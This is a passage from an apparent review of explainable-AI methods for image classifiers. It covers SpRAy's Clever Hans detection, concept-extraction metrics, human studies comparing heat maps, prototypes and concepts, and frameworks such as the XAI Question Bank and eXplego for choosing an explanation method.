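SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) starts from heat maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* to look for models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. They named the problem after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to calculate but was watching its trainer.

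The program computes a heat map with LRP for every image in a class and shrinks each map to a 20 × 20 grid. It then links each map to its nearest neighbours. The links form a matrix W, where 1 marks a linked pair and 0 an unlinked one. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links, the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

reveal how many groups there are. Suppose there are four heat maps, linked only in two separate pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. A weak link of 0.1 between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1 (our calculation). The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, but the principle is the same. A person then looks at the groups and works out what the maps in each have in common.

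One model tested with SpRAy was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design that summarises local image features. On photographs of horses its average precision was 80.5%, almost the same as a neural network's 81.6%. SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of the riding scene. The other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, highlighted a copyright tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares heat maps position by position, and the tag falls in a different place in each format.

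To confirm the shortcut, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse". The neural network's output, by contrast, hardly changed when they removed the tag.

The researchers had already noticed the tag by looking through heat maps, so SpRAy only recovered a known problem. But it also showed that the neural network was using the padding around photographs to recognise aeroplanes, which manual inspection had missed. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the borders by repeating the edge pixels, which for aeroplanes usually meant plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

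These interventions are better evidence than most metrics provide, because they show directly that the model uses the tag or the padding. But they don't measure how accurate the clustering is. Even if SpRAy had put half of the tagged photographs in the wrong group, adding the tag to the Ferrari photograph would still have made the model classify it as a horse.

### Why these tests do not match heat-map metrics

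The deletion test scores one heat map of one photograph. ACE's removal test measures the network's accuracy over 1,000 photographs, and a TCAV score describes a whole class. An explanation can be right about a class and wrong about a particular image in it. For example, "the classifier uses the copyright tag" is correct and important for the horse class, but about four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag.

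ACE's score also depends on settings that a heat map doesn't have. *ConceptExplainer*, a 2022 tool built on ACE, uses 10 clusters by default instead of 25, takes the activity from a different layer, and lets the user change both. If fewer clusters merged the three kinds of sea into one, removing the "top five concepts" would remove more of the photograph and probably cause more errors. The explanation would then look more important, although the network was the same. By contrast, each step of a deletion test on a heat map removes a fixed number of pixels. ACE's score also depends on the segmentation, because ACE can only find concepts that occupy a patch of the image.

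Someone also has to name each cluster. The removal test can show that cluster 7 matters even if nobody knows what it represents, but that result is little help to an ecologist who suspects that an animal classifier relies on grass. If one person names the cluster "grass" and another names it "savannah", they may draw different conclusions about what to repair.

Researchers have started to measure how consistent concepts are. *CBM-Bench* (2026) evaluates networks that classify through a layer of concepts. For each concept, it takes the images that activate the concept most, masks them, and has a vision-language model describe what remains in short phrases. The concept gets a high "polysemantic entropy" if the phrases have many different meanings. This is cheaper than asking people, but the score depends on which model writes the descriptions. *CFM* (2026) compares discovered concepts with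 parts that people have outlined, and had five annotators rate the consistency of each of 1,000 concepts.

### Scores for concepts and clusters

In 2023, Fel, Boutin and colleagues, in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, put several concept methods into one formula:

A ≈ UVᵀ.

A is the network's activity for a set of images, V is the list of concepts, and U records how much of each concept each image contains. K-means, which ACE uses, assigns each fragment to only one concept, so a fragment with both stripes and grass has to count as one or the other. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which a later method called CRAFT uses, can add concepts together. Principal component analysis (PCA) can also subtract them. The table shows results for ResNet-50. Lower is better in every column except sparsity.

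| Method | Reconstruction error | Sparsity | Instability | Distance from real activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Reconstruction error measures how much of the network's activity the concepts leave out, so it is a kind of completeness score. Instability measures how much the concepts change when the method uses a different subset of the images. K-means is the most stable method but has the highest reconstruction error. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise, partly because earlier studies found that people understand its concepts well.

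They also adapted the deletion and insertion tests to remove or add concepts in the network's activity instead of pixels. If the concepts come from the last layer before the output, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, RISE and Occlusion all get the best possible scores, because only a weighted sum remains after that layer and the no free lunch theorem doesn't limit explanations of linear functions. But these scores show only that the methods rank the concepts correctly, and the concepts may still be incoherent or incomplete.

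Clusters of whole images are easier to score when the correct groups are known. Thunold, Riegler and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Diagnostic Framework Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Clustering*, added coloured shapes to images of the digestive tract, multiplied each image by its heat map, and clustered the results. They scored the clusters with the Rand index, the share of image pairs that the clustering correctly puts together or keeps apart. For example, if two images have a yellow rectangle and two have a blue ellipse, a clustering that groups both rectangles with one ellipse gets three of the six pairs right and scores 0.5. The method scored close to 1, but bright artificial shapes are much easier to separate than most medical signs.

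Without labels, researchers can use the silhouette coefficient, which is higher when clusters are compact and far apart. It doesn't measure whether the clusters are related to the model's decisions. When Thunold and colleagues left out the heat maps, the images formed groups unrelated to the diagnosis.

*SAGE* (2026) reports a purity above 90% on two standard datasets, meaning most images in a cluster share the same misleading attribute. However, it clusters general-purpose descriptions of the images, not heat maps, so the groups describe the data rather than what a particular classifier uses. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, and reaches 100% if every image has its own cluster.

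SpRAy's results were much less encouraging in its hardest test so far, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026). The study used nine versions of five datasets with known shortcuts, such as the colour cast of a hospital's microscope images. In eight of them, each group of images that broke the misleading pattern had only eight training examples. Delzer and Bender tried several layers, clustering algorithms and settings, and inspected the results by hand, but they couldn't get usable groups for four of the nine versions, including both in which the shortcut was a person's gender. Some of the successes needed so much tuning that the researchers doubt whether someone who didn't already know the shortcut could repeat them. This is a serious limitation because the main reason to use SpRAy is to find unknown shortcuts.

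### Comparing concepts with heat maps and prototypes

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison. It evaluates Grad-CAM and CRAFT on 90 versions of three convolutional networks, saved at different stages of training. It uses the same four categories for both methods, but only some of the same metrics.

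| Quality | Metrics used for both | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness correlation | No consistent trend with accuracy for either method |
| Dependence on trained weights | Two randomisation tests | Zero or nearly zero for Grad-CAM; judged unsuitable for it |
| Robustness | Average and maximum sensitivity | CRAFT much more stable |
| Complexity | Complexity | Counts features for Grad-CAM and concepts for CRAFT |

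Only the robustness scores allow much comparison, and they require converting CRAFT's concepts into a combined heat map. Göller and colleagues attribute CRAFT's stability to the smoothing in this conversion. Part of the score therefore comes from the conversion, as with ProtoPNet on FunnyBirds. Grad-CAM was most stable on ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most modern of the three networks, and least stable on VGG16, the simplest, while CRAFT showed the reverse order. A framework therefore couldn't recommend a network for robust explanations unless the user had already chosen a method.

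CRAFT is easier than ACE to compare with heat maps because it can also draw a heat map for each concept in an image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses this link between the class and the image, and compares CRAFT with attribution methods in a framework that accepts any type of explanation. By contrast, *FastCAV* (2025), which speeds up the calculation of concept vectors, judges its effect on ACE only by looking at the resulting groups.

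For text, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) compares its own concept method with two others and with ProtoTEx, a prototype network. It represents each concept or prototype by its five most typical texts and has a language model summarise them. One metric is the share of concepts with an identifiable meaning. Concept-SHAP did better on this metric for a Twitter dataset, but many of its concepts repeated each other, much like ACE's three kinds of sea. People rated ProtoTEx lowest in most tasks. Showing five texts for every concept or prototype makes the comparison fairly even for readers, but texts can be easy to summarise even if the network didn't use what they have in common.

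## Human studies that compare heat maps, prototypes and clustered concepts

Human studies can compare types of explanation that share no metric, because a person can do the same task with a heat map, a prototype or a group of image fragments. The deletion test, by contrast, needs a number for every pixel. Human studies measure preference, which is what people say they like, trust or find clear, and usefulness, which is what they can do with an explanation, such as noticing that the network has made a mistake. Neither measures how faithful an explanation is to the network, because people can't see what the network computes.

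### HIVE: telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks at each step whether a photograph contains a certain prototype. The researchers recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and ran 19 studies with 50 people each. The average participant knew little about machine learning.

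Participants did one of two tasks. In the agreement task, they saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes of the same photograph and picked the class they thought was correct. All four methods explained classifiers of 200 bird species, and the researchers hid the species' names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

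| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: correct predictions believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Agreement: wrong predictions believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Distinction: right class picked when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Distinction: right class picked when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

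Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly. We calculate from the rates in the table that people with ProtoPNet's explanations would believe 59 of the 80 correct predictions and reject 9 of the 20 wrong ones. They would judge 68 predictions correctly, while someone who ignored the explanations and believed every prediction would judge 80 correctly.

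The best method depends on the task. Grad-CAM did best on the distinction task when the network was right, but on the agreement task its users believed correct predictions only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 20 for ProtoPNet and 18 for BagNet. This may be because a heat map is hard to judge without others to compare it with.

Grad-CAM's low score of 26.4%, about what guessing would give, doesn't show that its heat maps were unfaithful, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may well be convincing. When Kim and colleagues asked participants which class the network had chosen, the participants were right 53.6% of the time on photographs that the network got wrong. The maps gave them some idea of the network's choice but no sign that it was wrong.

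ProtoTree's score is harder to compare with the others because participants made only the last two decisions on the path through its tree. The full tree has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in a pilot study. Participants could understand a simple decision tree, answering 86.5% of questions about one correctly. The matches between prototypes and photographs were probably a bigger problem, because participants' ratings of their visual similarity had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's scores.

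Participants still put a high value on explanations, although these had not reliably helped them find mistakes. On average, they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars.

Newer prototype methods still have this problem. *EPIC* (2025) adds prototype explanations to networks that are already trained. In its user study, participants recognised correct predictions better than chance but had trouble identifying wrong ones.

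### ACE beside six prototype networks

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, compared ACE with six prototype networks on photographs of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their relatives. They also recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, but accepted only people who passed a qualifying test. They tested three things separately.

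The first was whether a prototype makes sense by itself. Participants imagined someone pointing to a highlighted patch as the reason for calling a picture, for example, a bird. They saw two such patches from different methods and chose the better one. In a second version, they could also answer "both" or "none".

The second was whether a prototype resembles the part of the photograph the network matched with it. Participants compared two such matches, again with and without the options "both" and "none".

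The third question was whether people could work out the network's decision. They saw the ten prototypes that best matched a photograph, each with a class number and a relative score, and guessed which class the network had predicted.

| Method | Patch chosen over another method's | Patch judged good | Match judged similar | Network's decision guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.3% | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
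| ProtoTree | 63.6% | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 51.7% | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 47.4% | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| SPARROW | 38.7% | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.0% | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 37.6% | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |

ACE did badly on both tests that included it, but the format put it at a disadvantage. Its explanation is a group of fragments, and Ghorbani and colleagues had found that people recognise these groups easily when they see several fragments together. Davoodi and colleagues showed one fragment in the first test and two from the same group in the second, so participants had little chance to see what the group had in common. The second test also measured something different for ACE, because participants compared two fragments from the data instead of a prototype and a new photograph. Davoodi and colleagues left ACE out of the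 third test because it doesn't classify anything.

The prototype networks did well on the third test even though people judged fewer than half of their matches similar. With ProtoPNet, participants guessed 96% of the decisions correctly but found only 40.4% of the matches similar. They may have guessed by counting the class numbers beside the prototypes, paying little attention to the pictures. ProtoPool's low score fits this explanation, because its prototypes belong to several classes and participants saw three class numbers beside each one.

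The test also used only photographs for which the ten best prototypes led to the same decision as the full set. For ProtoPool on birds, 12% of decisions met this condition. The high scores of the other networks therefore apply to the decisions that are easiest to explain briefly.

A match that looks wrong to people may still be faithful. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the cats and dogs with only one prototype for each of the seven classes, although the matches looked little like each other. To classify a photograph correctly, a network only needs to place it nearer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones.

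### A survey with photographs of animals

Stefanowski also reports a survey from Frackowiak's 2023 thesis, which compared ProtoPNet, ACE and RISE. Students and research staff completed 148 questionnaires. For each photograph, they saw up to six explanations without the methods' names and chose up to two as the best. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643.

Respondents preferred ProtoPNet for most animals, most clearly for the zebra, panda and tiger. They preferred ACE for the bison, and the two methods almost tied for the elephant. Respondents who had used explanation methods before preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while newcomers preferred ACE. A framework that recommended the overall favorite would therefore have recommended the wrong method to newcomers.

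The respondents also said which parts of each animal should matter, and their votes partly followed these expectations. ACE's score correlated most strongly with expecting an elephant's trunk to matter, and ProtoPNet's with expecting the stripes of tigers and zebras to matter. The survey therefore largely measures plausibility.

In a pilot study, the different graphical formats confused people and made comparison difficult, so Frackowiak redrew all the explanations in one style, with the highlighted region outlined in colour. This made the comparison fairer but removed much of what distinguishes the three types. The outlines left out the training patch that ProtoPNet offers for comparison and the other fragments in an ACE group. As on FunnyBirds, all three were in effect heat maps, and the points show which regions people liked. ProtoPNet can also explain only its own network, so some votes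 may reflect a difference between networks rather than methods.

### PASTA: predicting how people will rate an explanation

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected ratings on a much larger scale. Their framework, PASTA, covers 14 heat-map methods and 6 concept-based ones on four image datasets. The concept-based methods score named concepts that people chose in advance, such as "wheel" or "beak", rather than concepts found by clustering, as in ACE. PASTA includes no prototype network.

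The researchers trained 24 annotators in India to rate 21,100 explanations. Five annotators rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions, for a total of 633,000 ratings. Four questions concerned whether the explanation matched the annotator's own reasoning, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand, and whether people from different backgrounds would understand it. The other two concerned how much the explanation changed when the image changed.

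Annotators generally preferred heat maps to lists of concepts, but their ratings also depended on the network. When they rated how well explanations agreed with their own reasoning, Grad-CAM heat maps averaged 3.22 on ResNet50, 2.63 on a vision transformer and 2.40 on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. RISE applied to concepts averaged 3.28, higher than any of these, so always choosing heat maps would often be a mistake.

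Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained software to predict the ratings. A vision-language model converts each explanation into a list of numbers, taking a heat map as an image laid over the photograph and a list of concepts as text. A small network predicts the rating from those numbers. This method scores heat maps and concepts on the same scale, which ordinary metrics don't do.

The score is only moderately accurate. The best version of the software was tested on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data. Its predictions of how well explanations agreed with the annotators' own reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the annotators' most common rating. A single annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.84, although this is somewhat inflated because that annotator's vote helped decide the most common rating. The software's typical error was about one point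 on the five-point scale. Its correlation was lower, at 0.25, for ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand.

The researchers also compared the PASTA score with an earlier benchmark of how closely heat maps match human ones, and reported that the rankings were consistent. Both measures ranked Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, well behind RISE and Grad-CAM. But RISE came first by a wide margin on the earlier benchmark (an error of 0.44 against 0.70 for Grad-CAM), while Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than RISE on PASTA (3.15 against 3.11).

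The annotators' ratings were almost unrelated to the heat maps' faithfulness. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured faithfulness in four ways, by hiding relevant or irrelevant pixels with different kinds of noise or filling. Its correlation with the ratings was never stronger than 0.11, so it accounted for at most about 1% of their variation. Robustness was more strongly related to the ratings. Heat maps that changed more under noise got lower ratings for agreement with the annotators' reasoning, with a rank correlation of about −0.3.

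They also showed what can happen when a method aims only to please people. RISE normally weights each random mask by the class score S that the network gives to the masked image. The researchers replaced this weight with

w = λP + (1 − λ)S,

where P is the predicted human rating and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is ordinary RISE. At λ = 1 the network's output no longer affects the weights, and the heat maps began to highlight invented regions and leave out others. A selection framework that ranked methods by predicted ratings alone would encourage developers to build explanations like these.

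### Where preference, usefulness and faithfulness come apart

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues measured preference, usefulness and mathematical metrics in the same study. They divided 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology into three groups and showed each group heat maps from only one method: LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation. The participants' tasks included estimating the classifier's accuracy.

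The groups did not differ in trust or satisfaction. Grad-CAM improved people's abilities most, while Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics, which covered faithfulness, robustness, complexity and overlap with the object. A framework would therefore recommend Grad-CAM if it chose by task results and Guided Backpropagation if it chose by the metrics. It would have no basis for choosing from the questionnaires on trust and satisfaction. Some metrics were associated with people's understanding, but often in the opposite direction to the one expected.

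The metrics may not be the better guide even to faithfulness. Guided Backpropagation mostly highlights edges. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared some heat-map methods with edge detectors, which draw convincing outlines without using a trained model. Before relying on the high scores, a user should check that the maps change when the network's weights are randomised.

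People can also benefit from an explanation without liking it more. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tested a way of choosing similar examples as explanations. Participants found more of the model's mistakes and decided faster, but their ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction did not change significantly. The lack of a significant rise in trust may be good, because higher trust could have made participants less careful.

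People can even prefer explanations that are less useful to them. *Graphionale* (2026) compared diagrams with text for presenting a language model's reasons. On verbal problems, diagrams reduced excessive trust and helped people correct errors, but people were less satisfied with them. On visual puzzles, people liked the diagrams more but became worse at judging when to trust the model. These results are a reason not to use satisfaction surveys to choose any kind of explanation, although the study did not test explanations of image classifiers.

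An explanation can be useful without showing the network's reasons. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which participants could match their agreement with a system to its confidence when they saw a confidence score, but not when they saw heat maps. A score of 55% may prompt someone to check a prediction more carefully, although it doesn't show why the system is unsure. Any study of usefulness should therefore include a confidence score as a baseline. Otherwise, a framework might recommend a complicated explanation when a single number would be enough.

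### Whether a common task can replace a common metric

Testing different types of explanation on a common task partly solves the problem of comparing them. HIVE's percentages for Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet measure the same thing, unlike a sparseness score for Grad-CAM and a prototype count for ProtoPNet. In another such comparison, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that heat maps helped people no more than the nearest training examples did. When telling dog breeds apart, people who saw heat maps did worse than the AI alone.

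Kim and colleagues say that the main obstacle to human studies is the time and expertise needed to design the study and its interface, rather than money. HIVE's distinction study of Grad-CAM cost $70 for 50 participants, who took about seven minutes each. ProtoPNet took twice as long, so a similar study would cost about $136 at the same hourly rate (our calculation). A program like AutoXAI, which scores hundreds of combinations of methods and settings, couldn't run a new study for each one, so human studies are practical only for a shortlist.

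The participants are a harder problem. In Frackowiak's survey, people with and without experience had different preferences, and a bird expert might use ProtoPNet's patches much better than HIVE's participants did. Experts are also hard to recruit in large numbers. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who saw named concepts were 75% accurate, and those who also saw heat maps were 81.7% accurate. That improvement could be valuable, and it suggests that combining two types may be better than choosing one, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09).

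The interface can matter as much as the explanation method. In HIVE, participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations picked the right class 54.5% of the time when the network was right, while those in the study by Davoodi and colleagues correctly guessed 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions. Much of the gap probably comes from the display, although the tasks were not identical. HIVE separated the prototypes by class and hid their scores, while Davoodi and colleagues showed the scores and put the classes in one list. They also criticised HIVE for using ProtoPNet's bounding boxes, and drew closer outlines instead.

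*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) showed 24 people mock-ups of heat maps, concept scores and prototypes for photographs of birds, each in a static version and three interactive ones. Participants liked the static version less than one that named or located parts of the bird as they moved the cursor, although both gave the same explanation. The static concept scores confused sixteen participants. Some of them worked out what the scores meant by editing the bird's colours and watching the result, but many participants found this editing tool overwhelming. A low rating for concepts in a static survey may therefore be partly due to how the chart presents them.

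Results also depend on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested heat-map methods with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that each method's usefulness varied widely between scenarios. HIVE's two tasks also favoured different methods. A task that can test every type of explanation therefore doesn't represent every purpose, and the framework would still need to know what the user wants to do.

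Human studies cannot replace tests of faithfulness, because people may perform a task well with an explanation that misrepresents the network. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods for medical images, therefore recommends testing each claim separately. Researchers would first remove the highlighted region to see whether the prototype's similarity falls, then remove the prototype to see whether the prediction changes. Next, they would ask experts whether the prototype means anything. Finally, they would measure whether people decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone. A framework could adapt this order to heat maps and clusters by discarding unfaithful candidates with computational tests, then running the more expensive human studies on the few that remain.

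## From a user's question to a method: question banks, decision trees and language models

The best explanation depends on the user's task, so several guides start from what the user wants to know. They give developers and designers a table, a decision tree or a set of cards for matching a question in ordinary language to a type of explanation. A recent proposal would have a language model do the matching.

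### Nine kinds of question

In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller treated a user's need for an explanation as a question about the system. They reviewed existing post hoc methods, worked out which questions each could answer, and compiled the XAI Question Bank. AutoXAI later used it for the first step of its program. The table shows the question bank's nine categories with invented examples. The last three rows follow *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, a later guide by Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021).

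| Category | Example about a loan model | Explanations that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does it judge applications in general? | Overall feature importance, or rules or a decision tree that imitate the model |
| Why | Why did it reject this application? | Heat maps and other attributions, local rules, prototypes |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve the application? | Counterfactuals |
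| What if | What if the applicant earned more? | Plots of how the output changes with a feature |
| How to be that | What would have to change for approval? | Counterfactuals |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the decision? | Local rules, prototypes |
| Input | What data did the developers train it on? | Documentation |
| Output | What should the bank do with the score? | Documentation |
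| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy figures, documentation |

A user of an animal classifier might ask, "Why did it label this photograph 'zebra'?" This is a *why* question, which a heat map can answer. "What would have to change for the label to be 'horse'?" is a *how to be that* question and calls for a counterfactual. "Which other animals would get the same label as this one?" is closest to a *how to still be this* question, which prototypes can answer by showing similar cases with the same output.

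The match between questions and methods is looser than these examples suggest. Liao and colleagues list nine kinds of explanation, and seven of them, including heat maps, prototypes and counterfactuals, can answer a why question in at least some cases, so a user who asks only "Why 'zebra'?" has ruled out very few. The list also omits groups of image fragments such as ACE's, although these suit a how question about an image classifier better than a decision tree would.

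Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM to see whether the categories fit real products. The interviews produced 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and the bank's categories covered 124 of them. The researchers judged 22 of the other 46 too specific to one product and grouped the remaining 24 into five new forms of question, such as how the system changes over time and what has happened to other people who used it.

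The interviews also showed why the wording of a question isn't enough to choose a method. One designer said that people who analyse natural resources already reason by analogy, so similar examples help them more than a list of features. Another, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, found LIME unsatisfying because the why question quickly became a what-if question. LIME could give a garment's boot cut as the reason for poor expected sales, but it couldn't show whether a skinny cut would have done better.

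The 2021 guide goes further and names particular methods, including LIME, SHAP and ProtoDash for "why" questions, so the user still has to choose between attributions and prototypes. Liao and colleagues tried the approach with a team building a model that predicts unplanned hospital admissions and similar events. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. One participant contributed 12, which fell into six of the nine categories. A framework that returns a single method would have left most of that person's questions unanswered.

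One of her questions was whether she could adjust a patient's care. Liao and colleagues classed this as a "how to be that" question, which leads to a counterfactual. But a counterfactual shows which changes to the record would lower the *predicted* risk. If the model relies on the number of past hospital visits, the counterfactual might be a patient with fewer visits, and no doctor can change that number. Whether a treatment would help is a causal question, which may not be answerable from the model.

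The researchers acknowledged limits in both studies. The 2020 interviews covered designers at one company instead of end users, and Liao and colleagues called their table of methods "perhaps over-simplified". *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) later tested the question bank with users of an AI system, found needs it did not cover, and added 11 questions.

### Following a rejected applicant through a tree

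A decision tree replaces the table with a series of choices. *eXplego* (Jullum, Sjødin and colleagues, 2023) is an interactive tree that leads the user to one of 13 methods after two to five questions. All 13 are post hoc, model-agnostic and suitable for tabular data. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, or a developer acting for the applicant, would answer five questions.

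| Choice | Applicant's answer | Methods this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model or a specific prediction | Specific prediction | Permutation importance, SAGE, ALE plots, Data Banzhaf |
| Features or training observations | Features | Influence functions, Shapley values for clusters of training data |
| Observing the feature values or changing them | Changing them | Two kinds of Shapley value, PredDiff |
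| A continuous prediction or a categorical decision | Categorical decision | LIME, ICE |
| The same decision or a different one | Different decision | Anchors |

That leaves counterfactual explanation, which suits the applicant's question well. The third choice, between "observing" and "changing" a feature, is the easiest to get wrong. Observing shows how much the feature's value contributed to the prediction, while changing shows how the prediction would respond to a different value. In the earlier example of capped savings, the applicant's savings contributed to the score, but saving more would not have raised it. An applicant who said "I want to know how my savings affected the decision" could easily end up with Shapley values. Jullum and colleagues put practical examples beside each question to reduce such mistakes, but they report no test of whether users choose the right branch.

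The tree also stops at a family of methods, so a developer who follows eXplego still has to choose among counterfactual methods and their results, as Stępka and colleagues did. The answers concern only the kind of explanation, so two developers who give the same answers get the same recommendation, even if one has ten independent features and the other has hundreds of correlated ones. The tree does, however, separate Shapley values that respect the data distribution from those that ignore dependence between features. A search like AutoXAI's could follow.

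An older tree from IBM covers images and text as well. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents this tree, designed for the AI Explainability 360 software toolkit, and illustrates it with three users at a bank. A loan officer who wants to check an approval would choose a local, post hoc explanation based on samples, which leads to ProtoDash, a method that finds a few similar applicants. An executive who wants to understand the model as a whole would choose a global explanation and get a simpler substitute model. The rejected applicant would choose a local, post hoc explanation based on features, which leads to CEM. This method finds what in the application was enough for the decision and what had to be absent.

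This tree separates prototypes from heat maps but puts heat maps and counterfactuals on the same branch, so "Why was I rejected?" and "What can I change?" are not separated. In the 2019 toolkit this did little harm to the applicant, because CEM addresses both questions. The toolkit has since grown from eight methods to 21, according to *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods*, and a larger library makes finer branches more useful. Some branches in the original tree ended in a question mark, which told the user that the toolkit had no suitable method.

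Haas, Weiher and colleagues (*Navigating the XAI Forest*, 2026) built a newer tree after interviewing XAI experts and developers who were new to the field. They tested it with end users on a set task and concluded that it guided selection effectively and was accessible to non-experts. This is encouraging evidence that people can follow a tree, but it doesn't show whether the recommended explanation helps the doctor or loan applicant who receives it.

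### Cards for users and cards for methods

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, criticised the question bank because Liao and colleagues had not shown that the matched methods answer users' questions. They also objected that users could not comment on an explanation until someone had designed or built it. They proposed showing people mock-ups first, and drew cards for 12 forms of information. Eight are explanations, such as feature attributions, typical examples and decision trees, and four are background facts, such as the model's performance. Then 32 lay people sorted and discussed the cards for four tasks in health, safety, finance and education.

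Jin and colleagues used these sessions to compile the strengths, weaknesses and suitable goals of each form of explanation. Feature attributions, which include heat maps, are easy to understand but can mislead people into thinking that a feature caused the outcome. Typical examples, or prototypes, can reveal bias, though some users may not see why a typical case is useful. Counterfactuals suit people who want to improve an outcome but can be confusing. Both attributions and typical examples suit a user who wants to verify a decision, so here too the goal alone does not determine which one to use.

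The cards let users help choose an explanation before anyone writes code. But a card shows an ideal explanation, and the real one may be noisy or unfaithful. The human studies also showed that people's preferences poorly predict what helps them.

In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) doubt that any general table could match needs with methods. One property of a method can serve several needs, and one need can depend on several properties. "Privacy", for instance, might mean hiding the model, certain features or certain people's records. Prototypes made from real records might suit a bank that worries only about competitors copying its model, but not a bank that must hide its customers' records.

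Vermeire and colleagues therefore propose two kinds of card. An identity card describes a method, including what data and models it works with, what its explanations contain, how to run it, and how it produces its results. A needs card describes the use case, the user's background, the information the user wants, and constraints such as privacy. An expert fills in the needs card using a questionnaire, compares it with the identity cards, and documents the reasons for the choice. Researchers could reuse the identity cards, but an expert would have to repeat the comparison for each case. This is slower than following a decision tree, and two experts could reach different conclusions from the same cards. Vermeire and colleagues had not yet tested the proposal by showing the selected explanations to users when they published it.

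### The selection problem, premise by premise

In *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, Vlases and Morrison (2026) argue that software should take over translating a user's question into a method. They present the case as a chain of premises and conclusions.

They begin by defining a model as a function from inputs to outputs (premise 1a) and an explanation technique as a function that takes an input and a model and returns an explanation (1b). Different techniques may answer different questions (1c), and a user's uncertainty is specific at any given moment (1d). They write it as

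ω = (x, y, φ),

where x is the input, y is the output, and φ is the gap in the user's understanding, including why the user wants to close it. If E is the set of available techniques, only some of them can resolve this uncertainty (conclusion 1). Vlases and Morrison call this adequate set E\*(ω).

For the rejected applicant, x is the application, y is the rejection, and φ is not knowing what to change. If E contains a list of feature influences, a set of prototypes and a counterfactual, E\*(ω) probably contains only the counterfactual. For a loan officer who wants to check that the rejection is consistent with earlier ones, x and y are the same but φ is different, so prototypes may be adequate instead.

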